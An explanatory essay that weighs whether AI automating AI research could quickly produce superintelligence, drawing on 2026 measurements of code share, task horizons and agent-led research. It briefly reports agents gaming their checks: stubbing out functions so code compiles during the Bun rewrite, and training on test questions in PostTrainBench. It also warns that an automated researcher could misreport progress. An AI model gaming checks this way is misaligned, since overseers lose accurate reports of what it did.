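# Could AI that speeds up AI research lead quickly to superintelligence?

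## The claim and the ideas behind it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds both the best humans and human organisations at nearly all intellectual work. No system had reached that level by early December 2026. Some researchers expect one soon because AI systems are getting good at AI research, meaning all the work that produces better AI systems, from ideas and code to experiments and training. They reason that if AI could do most of this work, better AI would arrive sooner and do the research better still, leading to superintelligence within months or a few years. The systems that start this process would not need to be superintelligent.

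Writers disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as superintelligent. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, required a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as Brundage (2015) summarised it, requires a system vastly above human intelligence in virtually all areas. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but describes AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field. A system could fit Patel's description and fall far short of Chalmers's, so two people who expect the same progress in AI can give different dates for superintelligence.

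### How developers build and improve AI models

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, which developers train in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model's internal numbers are adjusted until it predicts an enormous body of text well. Developers call its remaining error the loss. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Post-training means everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

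Much research comes before the big training run. A researcher has an idea, perhaps a new mix of training data or a change to the model's design. Someone writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. If the gain seems likely to hold at larger sizes, the change goes into the next big model. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, divide the work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments running and fix bugs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes most progress as a routine: "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". If that description is right, it strengthens the case that AI could automate the work, since AI systems are already good at this sort of loop.

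AI research has three inputs: research labour, computing power ("compute") and data. They depend on each other. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that compute is only useful if researchers have something worth running on it. Companies also have to split their compute between training big models, running finished ones, and testing ideas (experiment compute). An AI system doing research uses compute just by running, so automated labour still depends on the hardware budget.

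Training data used to be mostly text from the internet and worked examples from human experts. In mathematics and coding, developers now rely heavily on problems with checkable answers, where the model learns from its own successful attempts. Labour can produce this kind of data. At the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI*, an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

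### Software and hardware progress

Software progress comes from better algorithms, data, code and training methods, while hardware progress comes from better chips or more of them. Researchers can measure software progress separately by tracking how much compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that this requirement falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, if training a model takes 600 chips three months this year, training an equally capable one next year would take 100 of the same chips three months.

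The figure depends on what is measured. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that the training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or only about two and a half times a year. They add that a fuller measure would count what models can do beyond predicting text, and would allow for methods that help only at large scale.

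AI could speed up hardware progress too. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. The two hardware loops depend on factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas new hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. The current debate therefore centres on a software intelligence explosion, in which a feedback loop in software progress alone compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

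### From Good's machine to the present claim

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*). He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

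Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. As Cunningham and colleagues show, an explosion may not follow even if AI does all the research, because ideas may become harder to find or some step in the loop may hold up the rest. Good also argued that the explosion would start with a machine most people would already call superintelligent, whereas in the present claim the explosion produces superintelligence.

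In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out what would follow from AI of only human ability, a lower starting point than the argument had used before. Chalmers quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research work, and AI systems running on those computers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds four years, so speed would pass any finite level within that time.

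Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinite result, and treats such results as a sign that something outside the model must take over first. The more doubtful part of the calculation is its assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the researchers' extra speed would only offset the extra work, and doublings would keep arriving every two years. If the work grew faster than that, progress would slow down. Speed is also different from intelligence, and Chalmers treats an explosion in one as logically independent of an explosion in the other.

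The current version of the claim doesn't require AI to match humans at everything. It requires only research-accelerating capabilities, meaning agentic operation and research-level reasoning that together are good enough to speed up AI research. Agentic operation means pursuing a goal over many steps with tools, such as running code and experiments, with little human direction. Research-level reasoning means solving problems, and choosing which problems to pursue, as well as a professional researcher does. A system with both could start the loop even if it were bad at other tasks, such as writing novels or negotiating.

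Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the prominent academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, estimate that OpenAI alone has the hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. On tests of AI research that allow up to eight hours, models produce about 500,000 tokens. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's models, and it doesn't account for whether millions of extra researchers would find enough compute for their experiments.

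Specialists disagree about where this leads. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where the participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting slower progress that levels off much earlier. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

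### The argument in numbered premises

Chalmers set out his own argument in numbered steps so that readers could see exactly what an opponent has to deny, and what the denial costs. Set out in the same way, the present claim runs:

1. AI that combines agentic operation with research-level reasoning can do most or all AI research.
2. This speeds up overall progress in AI.
3. Each improvement speeds up the next by enough to outrun diminishing returns.
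4. Limits on computing power, data and time do not stop the loop.
5. The loop runs as far as superintelligence.

Conclusion: superintelligence follows soon after AI systems gain these capabilities.

One can accept some of these premises and reject others. For instance, AI might do most of the research but speed up progress only modestly. If AI did nine tenths of a job instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would go only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports running into it when AI was writing most of the company's code and human review became a new bottleneck.

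The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* estimates one speed-up in engineering at 1.6 times and the resulting speed-up in AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of better models. Research uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful labour of researchers, therefore needs to be kept separate from the overall speed-up in AI capabilities, which is usually much smaller.

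According to Tadepalli, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates that AI research at Anthropic accelerated over the previous year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because the company would also have had good reason to give its researchers more compute. Even a large overall speed-up would not be an explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, ten years of progress would take five. That would matter a great deal, but for the pace to keep rising, each gain must make the next one come faster. Economists try to estimate this effect as the "returns to research effort".

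Cunningham and colleagues hold roughly this position about the present. They accept that AI is speeding up AI research, but they find by a rough calculation that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. They also think the feedback is getting stronger. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid progress can occur without any self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, so observers could misjudge in either direction whether it has begun.

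This is harder to see because people use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses. Researchers at METR (2026) found that some people use it for any feedback from AI into AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Ord uses the term in the wide sense, for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones, whether the result is an explosion, a fixed multiple on the speed of progress, or a brief acceleration that fades. Recursive self-improvement in that sense is already happening, but that is little evidence that an explosion will follow.

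Experiments need chips and time, which extra thinking does not supply, so a shortage of either could limit even strong feedback. Chan and colleagues note that a big training run can take three months or more. The loop could also continue without leading to superintelligence. Ord remarks that several well-known models of an intelligence explosion describe an "efficiency explosion", in which the same chips run more and more AI workers of the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues raise the related possibility that AI gets rapidly better at improving AI without improving as much at the wider range of work that people care about.

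Doubts about one premise often carry over to another. Davidson and colleagues point out that if extra intelligence turned out to help research little, perhaps because the real obstacles lay elsewhere, all of their feedback loops would weaken at once. Evidence that it helps a lot would strengthen them all. This makes the extremes, very fast acceleration or none, more likely than they would be if the premises were independent. If they were independent and each had a four in five chance of being true, all five would have about a one in three chance of being true together.

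### The practical conclusion

Some people also argue that companies or governments should set a threshold for research-accelerating AI, meaning a level of capability or AI-driven speed-up at which specified duties or limits begin. The five premises do not establish this. The proposal also requires that someone can tell, early enough to act, when a system has reached that level. Toner and colleagues warn that an explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

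The duties must then do more good than harm. Chan and colleagues, who support preparing such measures, concede that a badly designed one could let a government hold back every company except the one it prefers. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, this would mainly change who was in the lead. Someone could therefore expect an intelligence explosion and still oppose a particular threshold.

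Someone who expects only a moderate speed-up could still support a threshold for two of the reasons Ord gives for restricting recursive self-improvement. He worries that faster progress would outpace safety research and public deliberation, and that one AI system with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. Neither worry depends on progress accelerating without limit.

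## Why the claim needs both agency and research-level reasoning

The claim's first premise is that AI with both agentic operation and research-level reasoning can do most or all AI research. Current systems have some of each, so the two are easy to confuse. One way to tell them apart is to ask what a person still has to do.

Agentic operation, or agency for short, requires reliability because nobody directs each step. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates that a system with a 99% chance of getting each step right would finish only about 37% of such projects. At 95% per step, it would finish fewer than 1%. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can do much better.

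Solving a research problem that someone else has stated is different from choosing one to work on. Choosing means judging what is worth months of work, which odd results to investigate further and when to give up. Researchers often call this judgement "taste".

If a system reasoned brilliantly but couldn't act, people would have to pose every question, run every experiment and report the results, so research would move at their pace. A system that acted reliably but reasoned poorly would run many experiments that weren't worth running, and extra copies of it might not help. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that in the standard economic model of research, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that, as this model implies, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research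 than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### One research project, step by step

One of the field's easy early gains came from removing duplicated text from training data. Suppose nobody had tried it yet. The project might go like this:

| Step | What it involves here | Main capability |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Judge that duplicates matter more than the other things one could test | Reasoning (choosing) |
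| Design an experiment | Decide what counts as a duplicate, and plan a fair comparison between two small models | Reasoning (solving) |
| Write the code | Build a program that finds near-copies among billions of documents | Agency, with some reasoning |
| Run it | Start the training runs, watch for crashes and restart them | Agency |
| Interpret the result | Work out whether a difference in scores means anything | Reasoning (solving) |
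| Decide what next | Try a larger model, change the definition or drop the idea | Reasoning (choosing) |

The results are hard to interpret. If some test questions also appear in the training text, the model trained on the uncleaned data may score higher only because that data repeats them more often, and a careless researcher would then wrongly reject data cleaning.

Agency also lets a system go from one step to the next on its own. If a system can do all six steps but waits for instructions between them, a person has to restart it every time.

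Toner and colleagues arrange the same work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They warn that there may be little data on those rungs until shortly before full automation, when AI can do every task in AI research without human labour.

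### Three cases from 2026

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using the company's coding tool Codex, got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under $3. The graders had first marked several of those 49 wrong, but when they checked, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions.

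The agents had no human hints and acted for themselves to some extent. For one problem, about black holes in a four-dimensional spacetime, an agent was expected to find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. But physicists had already chosen each problem and made sure it had a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, which use known techniques to extend a known result. Such calculations come late in research, after someone has built a theory and found a good question to ask about it. In the researchers' experience, which they say they cannot quantify, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. Agents also tend to propose new problems about details that people find uninteresting.

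This ability alone wouldn't let a system accelerate research in the sense the claim needs, because it covers solving problems but not choosing them. AI researchers could use it to do more of their own calculations, though AI research relies more on experiments than theoretical physics does.

The second case is mostly an example of agency. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's model Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at once at the peak, and would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the rewrite was roughly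 33 times faster in calendar time. The 11 days ended when Sumner adopted the new code as Bun's main version, and security reviews continued after that.

Sumner chose the goal and the strategy, which was to translate everything at once and keep the new code as close as possible to the old. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to map one language onto the other, tried the method on three files, and then watched the agents and corrected their instructions. When he wanted every part of the program to compile, meaning to pass the language's basic checks, the agents achieved this partly by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, until he changed the instructions. He could trust the final result because Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, and the old program showed what the new one should do.

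Agents like these would speed up AI research, since much of it is engineering. They could write the code and run the experiments in the table above. But new research code usually has no older version to match, and the project didn't test whether Claude could have worked out that Bun needed rewriting.

In September 2026, OpenAI combined the two capabilities on a much harder problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether a smooth flow can break down is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that a smooth flow can break down under a smooth outside force, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after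 the first agents started. Writing and verifying the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, took another 17 hours.

The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years, and the agents had to find an approach as well as carry it out. But OpenAI's staff chose the problem, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove that smooth flows never break down and others to prove that smooth flows can break down. When agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. They also used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

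This is the closest of the three cases to what the claim needs. Even so, people decided to move the agents, which is much like deciding which research idea should get a company's computing power. A computer can also check a finished proof quickly and decisively, an advantage the agents would often lack in AI research. For example, finding out which of two designs will make a better model at a hundred times the current size may require a very expensive experiment. A similar team of agents could plausibly speed up AI research on problems with quick checks, such as making existing training code run faster. The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence about whether such a team could run a research programme.

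### Amdahl's law

In all three cases people kept part of the work, and Amdahl's law shows how much that can matter. Suppose a project takes one year when people do everything. Let p be the share of that time that goes on tasks AI can do, and suppose AI does them s times faster. The remaining tasks still take 1 − p years and AI's share takes p/s years. Dividing the old time by the new gives the speed-up:

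S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes half the work in a one-year project 100 times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 years, a speedup of about 2 times. If it makes 90% of the work 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 years, a speedup of about 9.2 times. When AI speeds up a fraction p of the work, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast the AI gets. This limit is 2 in the first example and 10 in the second.

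Beyond a certain point, then, how much of the work AI can do matters more than how fast it works. In the 90% example, making the AI ten times faster again would raise the gain only from 9.2 to 9.9. Extending it to 95% of the work, at the original speed, would raise the gain to 16.8. A system that writes and runs code superbly could therefore still speed up research less than hoped if people kept choosing the questions and interpreting the results, because their speed would soon limit progress.

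Liang applies the same reasoning to any work that people share with AI agents. Here the fixed part is the share of decisions that are too new for the agent to predict what the person wants. As long as that share is above zero, doubling the size of a task roughly doubles the human effort it needs. Better agents reduce the effort, but it still grows in proportion to the size of the task. Liang acknowledges that this follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The result could fail to hold if one high-level instruction settled many smaller decisions, or if agents learned as they worked. The model also leaves out agents that set their own goals, although a fully automated AI researcher would have to do something close to that.

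Liang also concludes that agents help people exploit existing knowledge but don't speed up exploration at the frontier. The Navier–Stokes proof, which came six months later, is strong evidence against that as a general rule. People gave the agents the question and some guidance, and the agents produced the new mathematics. The objection is still serious where nobody can state the question precisely or check the answer easily.

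What research can produce is also limited. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model-building than with others, causing "growth spurts" that fade once the parts it helps less with hold up progress. Some parts can also be improved only so far. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency.

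### When one task can make up for another

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, but researchers can adjust. Someone with plentiful AI labour might test all ten of their ideas instead of spending a week deciding which is best, using extra coding to make up for less careful judgement. Testing them all would take more experiment compute, which could become the limit instead, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

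Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of another, and higher values mean that it can do so more easily. In Tadepalli's model, people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and σ is below 1, the most that research output can rise, even with unlimited AI labour, is

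1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0 the exponent is 1, which gives Amdahl's limit again. Tadepalli's main estimate is σ = 0.61, which raises the exponent to about 2.6 and changes the results dramatically:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit at σ = 0 | Gain at σ = 0.61, with AI labour worth 100 times the human workforce | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 68 | 366 |
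| 99% | 100 | 101 | about 134,000 |

The third column is more realistic than the fourth, because no company has unlimited AI labour. At 99%, the amount of AI labour limits research far more than the remaining human tasks do. All these figures describe research output, so the overall speed-up in AI capabilities would be smaller.

The value of σ is very uncertain. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of automation across the whole economy and treats anything from 0 to 0.83 as possible. Automating 90% of AI research tasks might therefore raise research output tenfold at most, or it might raise it far more. Using Amdahl's law to rule out a large acceleration assumes that σ is close to zero, which the evidence doesn't establish.

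### Where the line has to fall

AI can take over research to different degrees. With assistance, people run the research and use AI for parts of a task, checking its work as they go. Under partial automation, AI completes whole tasks and people do the rest. Under full automation, no task needs a person. In superhuman research, AI does the work better than the best human researchers. These degrees needn't arrive in order. For example, the Navier–Stokes agents did something no mathematician had managed, while people still chose their problem.

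Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, surveyed the terms in this debate and found that most were coined once and never used again. An exception is ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"), which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Some analysts regard this full automation as the critical threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish work that AI could do from work that it actually does. A company might keep its researchers because of regulation or slow adoption, so staff numbers could be a poor guide to whether AI has reached the threshold.

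The claim requires AI that does more than assist researchers, but the AI doesn't need to be superhuman at research from the start. If humans keep doing a fixed share of the work, that share eventually limits the gain from automation. Full automation would remove this particular limit. Partial automation could also remove it if the human share kept shrinking quickly, and Tadepalli shows that progress could then keep accelerating even if AI never took over every task. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, the self-amplifying stage needn't begin at any particular level of capability, so a single test score can't show where it begins.

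The human share of the work may well be shrinking quickly. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. In his main estimate, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But this assumes that longer tasks are harder, and that a model able to do a task can also do every shorter one. A good researcher might choose a research direction in an afternoon, and that choice could be harder for AI than a month of coding. If so, the estimate is too optimistic about the tasks the claim depends on.

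Experts disagree about what happens to these tasks. Toner and colleagues describe four possibilities that came up at the July 2025 workshop held by their institution, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET):

- AI takes over more and more of the work, soon overcomes each bottleneck, and progress explodes.
- AI takes over more and more of the work, but the research yields too little to keep capabilities rising, and progress fizzles out.
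- Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest, as in Amdahl's law.
- The pie expands: as AI takes over old tasks, researchers find that further progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do.

In the expanding-pie model, progress may still be very fast, but people remain central to it. The model also challenges Tadepalli's calculation, which assumes a fixed set of tasks. If new human tasks appear as quickly as AI learns the old ones, the human share won't shrink.

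Toner and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion may be hard to rule out in advance because each side can easily explain away the other's evidence. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could take this as evidence that the models' general intelligence was limited, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer. When AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect fast progress see momentum, but those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were the easiest to describe and check.

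The slow side could say the same of the physics problems, the Bun rewrite and the Navier–Stokes proof, which all had a clear goal and a way to check the result. The evidence for the claim would be stronger if AI chose AI research questions itself and the projects turned out well. If researchers instead kept having to take on new kinds of work as AI absorbed the old, that would support the expanding pie view.

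## How much AI research AI systems do now

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at the companies that build them and helped run many of the experiments. People still made most of the decisions about what to research. The companies have the best data on this, but they choose what to publish. Outside researchers can test AI more independently, though usually on smaller problems.

### The share of code

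In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Anthropic calculates the share from the lines of code it can trace to Claude. The figure is probably too low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and other programs, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

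In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Articles later reported that this had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed this. In January 2026, a company spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). The share was much lower elsewhere. Fortune cites a study in *Science* that found AI was writing about 29% of Python functions in the United States on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

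Even an accurate count of AI-written code can overstate how much research work AI has taken over. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and still does, while Claude adds 400 lines of tools and tests that nobody would have written before. Claude now writes 80% of the code but has taken over none of the engineer's old work. In 2025, Anthropic found that 27% of the work its staff did with Claude was on tasks they would otherwise have left undone.

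The amount of code engineers produce is also an unreliable measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and METR (2026) suggests that AI code may be wordier than human code or barely useful.

### Work that AI leads

A more relevant measure is the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, report that this share rose at Anthropic from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" this work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

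That is a large change in five months, but the figure is still far below 80%, so people were closely involved in most of the work even though Claude wrote most of the code. The figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as a piece of work and as high-level supervision. Doing a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily mean making a quarter of the decisions that determine whether the next model is better.

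Supervision is getting harder. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools to keep track of the agents instead. Some of the work that Claude leads may therefore get little human attention because nobody has time.

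OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar shift. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every human workday. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

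Hours of agent work measure input. An agent can spend a day on an approach that fails, and four agents can try the same idea. The number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August. That number is closer to a measure of research, but the company's computing power had grown too, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

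Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how the company framed the questions.

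METR had reason to distrust such estimates. In 2025, it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and it randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. METR began a larger one later in 2025, but many developers didn't want to work without AI, so they held back tasks where they expected it to help most. METR's newer data (2026) suggested a speed-up, and the missing tasks probably made it look smaller than it was. The gap in the first trial between the effect developers believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect is still a reason to treat the fourfold estimate with caution.

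### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR also measures AI by the length of the tasks it can finish. It takes a set of mostly software tasks, finds out how long skilled people need for each, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, which may be much longer than the model takes. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

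Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what it could measure with its existing tasks. Anthropic says the horizon has been doubling about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. If that continued from 16 hours in April 2026, the horizon would reach a working month, or about 170 hours, around June 2027. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

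A long horizon is less useful if the model's work passes the test but isn't good enough to use. Whitfill, Wu and colleagues at METR examined this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and checks its fix automatically. The researchers showed maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, fixes that had passed this check. The maintainers would have turned down about half of them.

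The models in that study dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as human programmers normally can. The gap may be smaller now, since many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026. Even so, a horizon based on automatic scoring is better evidence of whether AI can make something work than of whether other people can build on it.

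### Research projects with a fixed goal

AI has done very well at research when someone else has set the goal and decided how to score the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run faster without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so Claude can't make real training runs 52 times faster, but the comparison with earlier models and with people is fair.

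Another experiment left more to the agents. Anthropic asked teams of them how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The researchers scored each method by how much of a gap it closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. With a floor of 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97% using about $18,000 of computing power.

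The agents designed every experiment themselves, but they ran for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result also didn't carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

Agents have done less well at a whole stage of model-building. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave them ten hours and one powerful chip to train a small pretrained model to do well on a chosen test. The agents had to find their own data and methods. The best agent's models averaged 23%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers had released. On one test of using software tools, however, an agent's model scored 89%, compared with 67% for the developer's version. Some agents cheated, for instance by training on the test questions.

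The developers had far more time and computing power than the agents, so the comparison understates what agents could do with the same resources. Companies have also released much stronger models since then. The cheating is a more lasting problem, because an automated researcher that manipulates its own measurements could report progress it hasn't made.

The system described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. One of its papers passed peer review at a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the conferences that host them, and Chan and colleagues call the result an early proof of concept. It shows that a system can go through all the steps of a research project, but gives little evidence of how often the resulting work would be worth having.

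### Choosing what to research

In another of its tests, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour. It showed AI models the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

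Those were moments when the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Let q be the share of decisions at which a researcher takes a detour. If the same rates held everywhere, the model would win this share of all decisions:

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This is above one half only if q is more than about 0.68, so the model would be the better guide overall only if researchers went wrong more than two thirds of the time. A model could still be very useful to a researcher who used it for a second opinion and could tell whether that opinion was good.

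AI can sometimes predict better than experts which of two research ideas will score higher. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained a model on pairs of ideas from published papers. When the ideas were about language processing, the model correctly picked the more successful one 64% of the time, compared with 49% for human experts. The model learned from pairs with measured results, which researchers rarely have when deciding whether a question is worth months of work.

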